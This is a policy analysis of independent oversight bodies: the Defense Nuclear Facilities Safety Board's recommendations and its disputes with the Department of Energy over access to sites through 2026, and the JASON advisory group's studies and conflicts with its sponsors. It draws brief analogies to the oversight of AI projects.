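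The department then strengthened the building. When DNFSB (2017) closed the recommendation on January 3, 2017, it credited the department with "numerous upgrades" to help the facility withstand an earthquake and said that more were under way, but it also noted "significant questions". The analysts had worried about an accident involving both an earthquake and a fire, and the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety*, an index of the correspondence, lists an August 2016 letter about vulnerabilities in the facility's fire suppression system.

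The Board still succeeded, because a department that had been willing to accept the risk spent years reducing it. But the process took more than seven years, and the building held plutonium throughout.

### Safety culture at Hanford

Hanford has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. In 2001 the contractor Bechtel National began building a plant to turn much of it into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer at the subcontractor URS, questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone worth a multi-million-dollar bonus. URS moved him to a basement cubicle with "no meaningful work", according to his lawyer (EHS Today, *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety*, 2011).

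His complaint prompted the Board to investigate. On June 9, 2011, it issued recommendation 2011-1, after finding that managers from both the department and the contractor discouraged workers from raising safety concerns. The danger was that engineers would keep quiet about a flaw in the plant that nobody else had found. The Board could not express this danger as a dose in rem, as the analysts had at Los Alamos.

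The department first asked for the Board's investigative files, saying it needed them to assess the recommendation, according to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 2011-1 Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. The request was delicate because the investigation concerned whether people at Hanford could speak up without being punished. The department responded to the recommendation on June 30 and September 19, 2011, and sent a plan on December 27. The Board approved the plan in March 2012. The department added to it that September and revised some of its deadlines in December 2012 and September 2013, according to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2011-1, Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*.

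By July 2015 the department had carried out nearly all its commitments, according to *DOE Nearly Done With Commitments on Hanford Plant Safety Culture* (Dillon and Schneidmiller, 2015). The Board scheduled an August hearing near Hanford on whether workers could now alert managers to problems. It did not close the recommendation until July 30, 2019, when its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, wrote that the department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes". The plant was still unfinished, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) gave 2036 as the date for starting to treat the most radioactive waste.

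Culture is harder to repair and inspect than a building. A department can hold every training session it promised and still have engineers who remember what happened to Tamosaitis, so the Board was probably right not to treat the completed commitments as proof that the problem was solved. But outsiders also can't easily check the Board's eventual judgment that the department had done enough.

### Why acceptance is not completion

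According to Offenhauer, the Secretary of Energy accepted every formal recommendation the Board made in its first two decades and drew up a plan for each. The Board commissioned Offenhauer's history, which is admiring in tone, but the Secretary's responses were public, so the claim is easy to check. Most advisory panels have much lower acceptance rates.

The statute makes acceptance the easier choice. A Secretary who rejects a recommendation has to reconsider it and then justify any final refusal to Congress, while one who accepts has to write a plan and can take years to carry it out if they explain the delay to Congress. A Secretary who doubted the Board's advice could therefore avoid a public argument by accepting it and moving slowly, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how often Secretaries were persuaded.

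The two cases suggest better measures. One is how long a recommendation stayed open, which was seven years at Los Alamos and eight at Hanford. Another is whether anything physical changed. POGO's 2018 *Public Comment on Nuclear Safety Board's Access to Information* credits the Board's recommendations with getting combustible materials removed at Savannah River and flammable gas monitors installed at Hanford in 2012. An aide to Senator Glenn had warned Congress in 1987 that hydrogen might build up and explode in Hanford's waste tanks.

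### The case against the Board

The contractors that run the weapons sites have long complained that oversight is too burdensome. In 2017 some of them asked the department to reconsider its manual for dealing with the Board, and a year later the department replaced the manual with a more restrictive order. The Board's budget is only part of the cost of its oversight, because the department and its contractors also pay for plans, upgrades and the time engineers spend answering the Board's requests.

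The usual reply, that an accident would cost far more, is plausible but incomplete. POGO lists improvements that it attributes to the Board without estimating what they cost or how much risk they removed. Congress had tried to address this in 2013 by requiring the Board to assess risk in its recommendations whenever it had enough data. The complaint about delay is weaker, at least for construction, because the Board's reviews are not allowed to delay a new facility. Congress had made exceptions for Rocky Flats and the new laboratory at Los Alamos.

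Critics also say that the Board duplicates the department's own work. The department has had a central safety office since 1985, when an internal report called its safety activities "a disgrace". It also has an office for dealing with the Board. According to GAO, Deputy Secretary of Energy Dan Brouillette told the Board in 2018 that its relations with the department had blurred the line between an outside adviser and the department that owned and regulated the sites.

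There is clearly some duplication, but Congress wanted it. Between 1979 and 1987 the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, wrote 21 reports on the weapons sites. It consistently asked for more independent oversight, because an internal office would have to trade safety against production whenever the department set its budget. Los Alamos is a good example of what the GAO feared. The department had the analysts, the rules and the alarming number, but according to POGO it did nothing for a year.

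The criticism of the Board's management is harder to answer. In 2018 the Board's inspector general and the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, both found that the Board had become less effective, mainly because the relationship among its members was divisive and dysfunctional. The members and the staff had lost confidence in each other, morale was very low, and outsiders doubted that the Board could do its job. Congress had apparently seen signs of trouble by 2015, when it forbade the chairman to withhold information from the other members and required the Board's approval for senior appointments.

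In the Board's defense, it had commissioned the Academy's review itself and acted on much of the advice. By 2025 it had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from the Academy, the inspector general and the GAO, and morale had improved. Bad management is also a reason to reform an overseer, not to do without one. Still, the conflict was damaging, because a body that cannot give orders depends heavily on other people's respect for its judgment.

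The most drastic criticism came from the Board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, who in 2017 proposed that the Trump administration abolish the Board. Congress had already told the Board in 1997 to assess "the value of and the need for" its own work, according to a note in the U.S. Code. But the alternative under discussion then was external regulation of the weapons sites, which would have meant stronger oversight. Sullivan's proposal would have left nuclear safety at the sites mostly to the department, as it had been before 1988.

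Congress kept the Board and confirmed its authority in a December 2019 law, but the episode exposed a gap in the Board's independence. The Secretary of Energy has no say over who leads it, but the President chooses the chairman from among the members, and the statute does not require that person to believe in the job. The Board's design limited the damage because Sullivan had only one vote out of five. Under Dicks's 1987 bill, a single administrator would have run the whole agency and could have suspended work at the sites.

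## The dispute over the Board's access to weapons sites, 2018 to 2026

Because the Board can only advise, its influence depends on what its engineers can find out. The Department of Energy has restricted their access twice since 2018. The first time, Congress amended the statute and the department replaced its order. The second time, the department repeated several of its arguments to a Board with only one member left.

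### Order 140.1 and the agreements of 2022

Order 140.1 replaced the department's manual in May 2018. It sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. It also let the department decide what access the Board should have and withhold documents that officials were still deliberating over. The Board's staff estimated that the order could remove about 70 percent of facilities from their view. The staff had an interest in the outcome, and the percentage doesn't measure how much of the danger was in those facilities, but even a much smaller loss of access would have mattered.

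The Board questioned department officials at a public hearing that August. Its staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including some about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the plutonium facility there (Insurance Journal, 2018). The officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to put the order on hold.

Congress sided with the Board in a defense act of December 2019, which narrowed the Secretary of Energy's grounds for refusing access. The amended statute also bars the Board from publishing deliberative information that the department gives it, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to receive any. The department replaced its original order with Order 140.1A in 2020. The GAO then found that the original order had conflicted with the statute by letting the department decide what the Board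 could see. According to DNFSB (2026), a letter reviewing this history, the GAO also found that the statute had not restricted the Board's access to deliberative documents even before the amendment.

In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to put their working arrangements in writing. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement that June. Among other things, the agreements covered electronic access to databases at the sites and the Board's role in reviewing draft safety rules.

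The department did not refuse any of the Board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. Relations had therefore improved before anyone signed the agreements, and the change of administration in January 2021 may explain the improvement better than the agreements do.

### The tritium facilities at Savannah River

In a separate dispute, the department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, in which the Board asked for safety improvements at the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium. The Board worried that an accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could give nearby workers a significant dose of radiation. No Secretary had rejected a formal recommendation during the Board's first two decades.

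In October 2023 the Board instead used its power to demand reports, requiring annual updates on the department's progress in upgrading the safety systems and finishing its analyses of the danger. This was weaker than an accepted recommendation, but it kept the department reporting on the problem until it missed the report due on April 4, 2026.

Recommendations that the department accepted have not always achieved more than those it rejected. In Recommendation 2020-1 the Board argued that the department's nuclear safety rules were too weak to ensure adequate protection at every site. The department agreed to a plan, and experts from industry, the department and the Board drafted a new safety order, which the department was supposed to issue by December 2024. DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress in January 2026 that the department had told the Board in May 2025 that it could not estimate when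 the order or two related standards would be ready. The department had issued none of the three by July 2026.

### A Board with one member

The Board has had no quorum since January 2025, according to a Seattle Times article quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). That July, its letterhead listed only two members, Acting Chairman Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. Even so, DNFSB (2025) told Congress on July 1 that it had no denials of access to report from the previous six months.

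Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025. The day before, DNFSB (2025) wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Summers would delegate some of his powers when he left, including the power to require reports from the department. The Board's engineers could therefore keep inspecting and asking questions.

They could no longer count on formal recommendations. Malone reported that month, in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, that the Board would lose its ability to issue them by January unless the administration filled some seats. In practice, it had probably lost that ability already, because Lee had no colleague to give the required agreement.

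This loss is easy to exaggerate. Allison Bawden, an official at the GAO, had seen no evidence that safety had eroded while the Board lacked a quorum, according to The Seattle Times (2025). She thought this could change if the Board could not make recommendations. Accidents at the weapons sites are so rare that a few months without one show little about whether safety has eroded.

The empty seats also gave the department an excuse. Some of its career officials claimed it had left certain requests unanswered because the Board had no quorum. The legal argument for this is that the Board is entitled to what it "considers necessary", and a Board without a quorum arguably cannot consider anything. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum and that the Board had properly delegated some of its functions to its staff. Her reading is more sensible, since otherwise a President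 could end the department's duty to cooperate just by not appointing anyone.

### From delays to refusals

The first sign of trouble was the department's delay in answering the Board's requests. In its January 2026 report, the Board said the department had left several requests unanswered in the second half of 2025, though it had not formally denied any.

One of them concerned PULSE, the underground laboratory in Nevada. The Board's staff had preliminary concerns about how it would protect people from fire, and tried for five months to discuss them with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons program. The NNSA's own experts had concluded that exempting PULSE from safety requirements was not technically justifiable. Its leaders nevertheless granted a conditional exemption from requirements on life safety, automatic fire suppression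 and underground facilities while the Board's staff were still waiting. The delay therefore had much the same effect as a refusal, but the department had no formal denial to defend before Congress.

In late January the NNSA began to withdraw access that the Board's staff had held for years. It refused to let them back onto a regular call on which its sites discussed safety problems, but sent them the slides. Without notifying them, it stopped sending them reports from two senior managers in Nevada and, in February, cut off their access to the Nevada site's databases.

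The department gave its written justification later, in a March 10 memorandum to field office managers from James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office. They instructed staff who doubted whether a request fell within the Board's authority not to provide anything, to tell the Board that they needed to review the request, and to pass it to headquarters and the lawyers. Order 140.1A stayed in force, but where it or any other existing order conflicted with these instructions, staff were to follow the memorandum until the department rewrote the order.

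The Board first tried to resolve the matter informally. Its acting general counsel raised legal objections with the department's lawyers on March 18 and asked for a meeting. In April the Board's staff discussed the "recent trend" of denials with the Nevada field office's general counsel, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). On April 29 Lee wrote to Wright, listed 12 unmet requests and gave him 30 days to explain how he would deal with them. Her letter also mentioned "recent productive engagements", so the two agencies were still talking. Wright had not replied by July.

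On July 10, DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that the Board had received eight explicit denials, four of them after Lee's letter. It also listed nine overdue requests that the Board considered "constructive denials", including two that were no longer relevant and were listed only for completeness. The Board called its access problems the most significant in its history. This is its own judgment, and Order 140.1 might have restricted its access more if Congress had not intervened. But the 70 percent figure from 2018 was an estimate of what the Board could lose, whereas by 2026 its staff had lost access to meetings, databases and reports, and could not carry out some safety reviews.

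The NNSA gave various reasons for its refusals. It stopped sending a weekly report from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, saying the report contained deliberative information. It excluded the Board's staff from planning sessions on repairs and upgrades, which they had attended for a decade, saying the sessions were "pre-decisional" and mostly concerned facilities outside the Board's remit. When the staff asked for a schedule of underground experiments, the NNSA replied that this went beyond the Board's "specific mission and operational focus".

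In other cases, the NNSA objected only that the material was internal. It wanted to permanently exempt two facilities at the Pantex plant in Texas from basic nuclear safety requirements, and its specialists had written technical reviews to support the exemptions. The NNSA would not show the Board these reviews because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". This is a weak reason for refusing an overseer, since most of what an overseer needs to read is internal.

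### The electrical testers at Pantex

The most worrying case concerned the electrical testers at Pantex, where workers assemble, take apart and refurbish nuclear weapons. Workers use the testers to check, among other things, that certain safety components in a weapon work. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. The plant's own safety analysis treats the testers as part of its protection against an accident.

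The Board's staff set out to review how safe the testers were and asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories. The NNSA cooperated at first, supporting a meeting at Pantex on January 28 and 29 and another with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, it paused the review and withheld the documents while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. Four months later it had not given an answer.

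Nothing in the Board's letters suggests that the testers are faulty, and the NNSA may have checked them thoroughly itself. But the Board had a specific reason to look closely at equipment at Pantex. After workers made allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe during this work, the Board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements. The department also missed the April 15, 2026, deadline to respond.

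### Two readings of the statute

The statute entitles the Board to prompt and unfettered access to "such facilities, personnel, and information as the Board considers necessary" for its responsibilities, and requires the Secretary to "fully cooperate". The department and the Board disagree about the scope of these requirements in three areas.

The first issue is jurisdiction. McConnell and Sosson argued that the Board may oversee only defense nuclear facilities and that the department may refuse requests that go beyond them. They were right that Congress limited the Board's responsibilities, and the Board cannot extend them by declaring that it considers something necessary. For example, a manager could reasonably question a request from the Board's engineers for the maintenance records of an ordinary office building.

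However, the department also wants to decide the doubtful cases, and its reading is much weaker there. The words "as the Board considers necessary" let the Board decide. The only exceptions concern an individual's security clearance and duties. The department could try to stretch the duties exception by arguing that nobody's duties can extend beyond the Board's jurisdiction, but Congress responded to a similar claim in Order 140.1 by restricting the department's ability to refuse access.

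The department's approach also causes practical problems. The NNSA resumed sending the Nevada managers' reports in March, but blacked out everything it considered unrelated to defense nuclear facilities. The Board objected that these redactions could hide important safety information. For example, a report might describe an electrical fault under the name of an ordinary building, even though the same power line supplied a nuclear one. The Board's engineers could not tell whether a redaction mattered without reading the redacted text.

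The second area is deliberation. The memorandum barred field offices from giving the Board draft standards or "executive deliberative information", and limited the Board's authority to standards that currently apply. Keeping some discussions private is sensible, because officials may be less candid if outsiders read their drafts. McConnell and Sosson also wanted to protect the "Executive privileges" of the President and the Secretary, and a statute may be unable to override a valid constitutional privilege.

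Congress had already addressed the worry about candor by letting the Board see deliberative information but forbidding the Board to publish it. By the Board's account, the department acknowledged the Board's right to such information in Order 140.1A and in the memorandum of understanding, which weakens a possible reply that the rule covers only what the department chooses to share. The privilege argument is also less convincing because the Board is part of the executive branch, as McConnell and Sosson acknowledged.

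Under the department's rule, much of the Board's advice would come too late. If the Board's engineers cannot read a safety rule until it takes effect, they can only object after the department has committed to it. An overseer of an AI project would have the same problem if it could not read a plan for releasing a model until the project's leaders had approved it.

The third area is nuclear weapons. McConnell and Sosson relied on a clause that excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. They left out the next sentence, under which the Board "shall have access to any information on atomic weapons" that the department holds and the Board needs for its work. The Board accepts that it does not oversee weapons design, but argues that Congress wanted it to oversee assembly and disassembly. It cites a congressional conference report from the early 1990s that anticipated the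 Board's need for information about weapons.

The testers at Pantex are close to the limit of what the Board may oversee, since they check parts of the weapon itself. The Board still has the better argument, because it wanted to prevent an accident to people working inside a defense nuclear facility. On all three points, the department has identified real limits on the Board's oversight, but it has used them to restrict the Board's access, which the statute defines more broadly.

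### More production and fewer rules

The department withdrew access while it was speeding up weapons production. In August 2025 the NNSA's acting head set up a team to improve the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The team's charter covered reducing safety requirements, simplifying waste policy and reevaluating the controls that prevent an accidental chain reaction. The Board asked for the team's draft plan by October 24 and still had not received it by the following July. The Board also requested a study of pit production that the department's assessment office had finished, but did not get it.

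The department was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. One longstanding principle is that workers' exposure to radiation should be as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already under the legal limit. The Board asked for a memorandum from the Secretary on eliminating this principle from all the department's directives and regulations, and for the draft changes to the department's main rule on protecting workers from radiation, but received neither. In December 2025 the Board had also requested a list of regulations that the department might allow to expire. The department never sent it, and in May 2026 it issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several regulations.

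These changes could be reasonable. Some of the old rules may not justify the burden they impose, and the government is entitled to want more weapons and simpler regulations. But mistakes in a new rule are much harder to find if the people who would look for them cannot read the draft. An internal check was affected too, because the department stopped using its established system for comments on draft directives, through which its own safety experts had also raised objections.

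The government shutdown that followed the lapse in fiscal 2026 funding showed why a second set of observers is useful. The department furloughed most of the NNSA's federal workforce, for the first time in recent history, while its contractors kept working. Six of the NNSA's seven field offices eventually kept on some of the federal staff who watch nuclear work at the sites, but their duties did not always match the amount of work going on. As a result, some contractors carried out significant nuclear operations with little daily oversight from the department. The Board kept its resident inspectors on duty throughout and in April advised the department to plan better for the next shutdown (DNFSB 2026).

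### The second half of 2026

Most of what the public knows about the denials comes from the Board. The department did not immediately answer a request for comment on the July report, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The March memorandum, which Lee attached to her letter, is the fullest public account of the department's reasoning.

In August, Senator Patty Murray of Washington State, where Hanford is located, told The Seattle Times that workers deserved "unobstructed safety oversight" from the Board. Congress responded to the first dispute by amending the law in 2019, but another such amendment might achieve less because existing law already favors the Board on most of the disputed points. The law helps less when a Secretary does not reply. The Board must report to Congress every request that the Secretary denies, but the department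 can avoid issuing a denial by leaving a request unanswered. Congress could close this gap by treating silence after a fixed deadline as a refusal that the Secretary must justify.

In late November, Neugeboren reported that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site. With Lee as its only member, the Board would need at least two new members to regain a quorum.

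## The JASON advisory group

Unlike the other three bodies, JASON chooses its own members, so a President cannot paralyze it by leaving seats empty. But it depends heavily on its sponsors, the government agencies that pay for its studies and decide who may read them.

### How JASON works

JASON began as a group of physicists but now has about 70 members from many fields, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, which reproduces a Pentagon contract notice. Most work at universities and hold security clearances. Few publicly identify themselves as members, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for conflicts of interest, although some published reports name their authors.

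MITRE, which manages the group under a contract with the Defense Department, prepares a proposal for each study, arranges at least four meetings a year, and provides the secure rooms and computers that members need for classified work. The members hear briefings, do most of their analysis in the summer and write a report, and the agency that commissioned the study owns the result. In 2019 the group was structured to do 10 to 15 studies a year, according to a person familiar with it cited in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*.

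JASON's members have careers elsewhere, so a sponsor who dislikes a report cannot threaten their main jobs. The group also works for several agencies and can survive losing one of them, as long as the contract those agencies share stays in place. It does poorly on the other measures of independence, because it has no legal right to documents, no power to halt work and no right to a reply.

A study can be much less useful when its sponsors control the questions. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) reviewed a JASON study of the Department of Energy's program for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. The department had not asked which projects were essential or whether their benefits justified their costs, so the report was little help in deciding what to fund. Mello also argued that JASON was not independent because many members, including the physicist Sidney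 Drell, had close connections to the department. That objection is harder to act on, since few people who had never worked with those running the program could judge it.

Sponsors can also withhold JASON's reports from the public. When the Department of Agriculture refused to release a JASON report on crop production, its lawyers claimed the report was part of the department's own deliberations, according to Aftergood. By this reasoning, an agency could withhold almost any outside advice it had paid for.

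### Tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia

JASON's members have occasionally chosen their own questions to study. In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States might "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson and three colleagues, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, were appalled and decided to study the idea systematically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

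*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, set out to evaluate the military consequences of a decision to use the weapons, concentrating on whether they would help the United States. It also considered what would happen if the enemy responded with nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's work of the same title describes a section on how hard it would be for the Soviet Union or China to supply nuclear weapons to guerrillas in Vietnam, and on how vulnerable American bases were. The targets the report examined included a helicopter park at An Khe and the harbor at Da Nang.

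The study concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia would offer "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost" (quoted in Kucia, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*). American forces were concentrated in a few places, so they would be vulnerable if the other side obtained even a small number of warheads. The political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (Nautilus Institute, *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*). Military and political objections were a good way to argue with the Pentagon, because they gave even officers unmoved by moral objections a reason to reject the idea.

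It is much harder to say whether the study changed anything. The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it had many other reasons not to, and the remark Dyson heard may never have been a serious proposal. The report is dated March 1967, though Weinberg later thought the work must have been done in the summer of 1966. It stayed secret until the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained it after a 19-year wait, so it could not have influenced public debate during the war.

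### The sensor barrier in Vietnam

JASON's best-known study also came from the Vietnam War. The Pentagon wanted to stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from moving south under a jungle canopy that hid them from the air. The scientists proposed that aircraft drop remote sensors into the jungle to detect their movement.

The military built a system of this kind. It was controversial and "didn't work perfectly", according to WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, but it laid the groundwork for the sensors that modern armies use to follow a battle. The study had a much more visible effect than the one on nuclear weapons, whose best result would have been that nothing happened.

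But the scientists had gone from judging the military's ideas to supplying one of their own. If the Pentagon had later asked JASON whether the barrier was working, the members who proposed it would have had reputations to protect. They would also have relied on the same assumptions they used to design it, such as how easily an enemy could fool the sensors. An oversight body can be co-opted in this way without any pressure from its sponsor. Dyson disputed JASON's part in the barrier and attributed the work to a separate group called Jason East. If he was right, this concern applies to that group instead.

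An overseer who understands a system well enough to criticize it will often see how to improve it, so a rule against proposing solutions would waste a lot of expertise. A more practical rule would be to have someone else evaluate whatever the overseer designs. In a single AI project, for instance, members of an oversight body who invented a method of monitoring models should not also certify that it works.

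### Nuclear testing

By 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding what kind of nuclear test treaty to seek, and particularly whether it should allow very small tests. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) examined the experiments and analysis behind the government's understanding of each weapon it planned to keep. It also assessed whether more underground tests, under various limits on explosive size, would add significantly to confidence in those weapons.

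JASON concluded that the United States no longer needed tests to keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed a complete test ban. Heritage complained that Drell had supported the opposite view as recently as 1992 and had not explained the change. It also pointed out that JASON had acknowledged that tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence in the weapons, and that an unforeseen problem might require the United States to withdraw from a test ban treaty. Drell could reasonably have changed his mind after examining each weapon in detail, but Heritage was right that JASON did not find sub-kiloton tests useless.

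The study's caveats made it useful to both sides. On August 4, 1995, a day after the date on the study's summary, a senator quoted from the summary in a debate, arguing for spending $50 million on very small tests in Nevada. The Department of Energy released the full summary later that day. One week later, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

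Defense One credits the study with helping to bring about the treaty. The study plausibly had some influence, since Clinton could hardly have promised a complete ban if his scientific advisers had just called tests essential. But such a big decision must have been under discussion for much longer than the week between the study and his promise. The Senate also refused to approve the treaty in 1999.

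### How long plutonium pits last

A pit is a shell or sphere of plutonium in the first stage of a nuclear weapon, called the primary. Conventional explosives compress the pit to start a chain reaction, and the energy from the primary sets off the second stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if the primary produces too little energy, the second stage fails completely. Plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages itself, so the government wanted to know when its pits would become too old. The NNSA had based much of its case for making new pits on an estimated lifetime of 45 years, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the agency's plans.

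Congress ordered an independent review of research by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which design the weapons. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) describes three kinds of evidence that the laboratories used: records of past underground explosions with pits of various ages, computer simulations of how primaries would perform, and experiments on old plutonium, including samples aged artificially by adding a faster-decaying form of the metal. JASON's members heard briefings on this work between July 2004 and June 2006 and judged whether it supported the laboratories' estimates.

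The calculation compares a weapon's margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. The margin is how far the primary's performance exceeds the minimum it needs. The government certifies the weapons every year, which requires M to be larger than U, so a pit reaches the end of its life at the time T when M(T) = U(T). If aging reduces the margin by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, then

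T = (M₀ − U₀) / S,

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit.

Suppose a weapon starts with a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 units of margin a year. Its pit would last 120 years, but only 60 if the true loss were 0.1 units a year. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how well scientists know the rate of aging. Hemley and colleagues warned that when a weapon's initial margin is barely larger than its uncertainty, different ways of handling the errors give different lifetimes.

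JASON concluded that most types of primary, the first stage of a nuclear weapon, had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with respect to plutonium aging. For the rest, the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the effects of aging. JASON found no sign that the plutonium was swelling as some materials do in nuclear reactors. The evidence on the metal's strength was weaker, because the laboratories had tested it by deforming plutonium slowly, while a weapon compresses plutonium extremely fast.

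The NNSA and its critics drew different conclusions on the day the study went to Congress. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) led with its laboratories' more cautious estimate of at least 85 years for most pits. The agency's Administrator, Linton Brooks, said other factors controlled how long a weapon would last. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006) claimed the finding seriously undermined the case for new weapons and factories. Brooks was right that explosives and other parts age too, but engineers can replace many of them without making a new pit, so the critics had the better argument about factories, at least where the case for them rested on aging.

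The 2006 study seems to have had a large effect. It significantly reduced the pressure to resume large-scale pit production for some time, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Mello (2020) notes that in December 2012 Los Alamos told congressional staff it did not need to make new pits to replace aging ones in deployed weapons.

### The 2019 letter

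By 2018 the NNSA had a plan to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. Senate appropriators asked for a new JASON study of how pits age, but the subject was too large for one summer. The NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would start with a short letter and a longer study might follow.

Each side could quote JASON's letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) later sent to the Senate. JASON found no "impending issues for the stockpile" but said that the laboratories had not given research on aging enough priority over the past decade. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", because rebuilding the factories and expertise would take a long time, and by then some pits would be 80 years old.

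The trade publication Exchange Monitor read this as a call to start building immediately, while Mello thought the letter affirmed the 2006 conclusions. Both readings have some basis in the text, but the unclassified letter gives almost no evidence for its advice on production, and the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) reasonably called it "conclusory".

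The NNSA may have contributed to this by asking what else the government could prudently do "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON was free to challenge that premise but did not. JASON also depended on the NNSA for its survival at the time, after the Pentagon had ended its contract. There is no evidence that this affected the letter, in which JASON criticized the NNSA's research and gave a sensible reason for starting early. Still, an overseer should not have to judge the largest plans of a sponsor it depends on to survive.

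The letter could not have caused the production plan, because the NNSA had adopted the plan a year earlier. The NNSA later used the letter to help justify the plan. The advice on research may have had more effect, since the NNSA began a ten-year program on aging in 2021. But another advisory committee had made the same criticism in 2018, according to GAO (2024), and scientists had by then begun to observe some effects of aging.

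### The 2026 study

JASON did the longer study only after Congress commissioned it again, in an appropriations act for fiscal 2024, and finished in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the expansion of pit production, requested the two-page unclassified summary, and in July the NNSA released it with all the text blacked out. The group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) asked whether the agency was suppressing results that did not suit it. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA released the summary's text on August 7 but withheld the full report.

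JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that weapons plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expected updated estimates for each weapon by fiscal 2030 and recommended that the NNSA establish production capabilities "that may be needed" if aging causes trouble later.

Critics again saw this as a victory. Jay Coghlan, who heads Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said the aging "excuse doesn't really hold water", but the NNSA interpreted the study differently (Fretwell, 2026, *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*). The agency had written in a draft environmental statement that it would have to replace many aging pits "in the coming years" to keep the stockpile reliable (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2026, *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*).

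The summary gives little support for that degree of urgency. But Nuclear Watch also went too far when it said the study showed little or no change since 2006. The earlier review found no evidence of harmful aging over a century or less. The new summary reports gradual changes in the metal and gives no minimum lifetime. It supports being able to make pits but doesn't establish how many the country needs or how soon. The classified report may be more definite, but only the NNSA and the people it allows to read the report can use it to settle the argument.

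### The break with DARPA in 2002

JASON has twice come close to shutting down because of a dispute with a sponsor. In 2002 its sponsor was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency. DARPA wanted to decide who joined the group and JASON refused, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). DARPA's director, Tony Tether, then pushed the group out, Gizmodo reports.

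JASON survived by moving to a more senior Pentagon office, the one responsible for research and engineering. Physics World says MITRE took over managing the group as part of this arrangement, but MITRE's name was already on the 1995 study of nuclear testing.

The outcome preserved JASON's most important form of independence, control over its own membership. If DARPA had won, it could gradually have filled the group with people who liked its projects, and readers of the reports might never have noticed. JASON could refuse because another part of the Pentagon was willing to sponsor it. NASA's safety panel had no comparable way to refuse when NASA rewrote its charter in 2001 and replaced most of its members.

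### The Pentagon's decision in 2019

The research and engineering office ended the arrangement in 2019, when it cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract. Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, told Defense News that the office now needed only one study, so a contract for many no longer made economic sense. She said the department still wanted independent advice and might use JASON again.

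This explanation makes sense for the office but not for the other agencies that used the contract, because one study could not sustain the group. JASON needed several million dollars a year, while the Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering.

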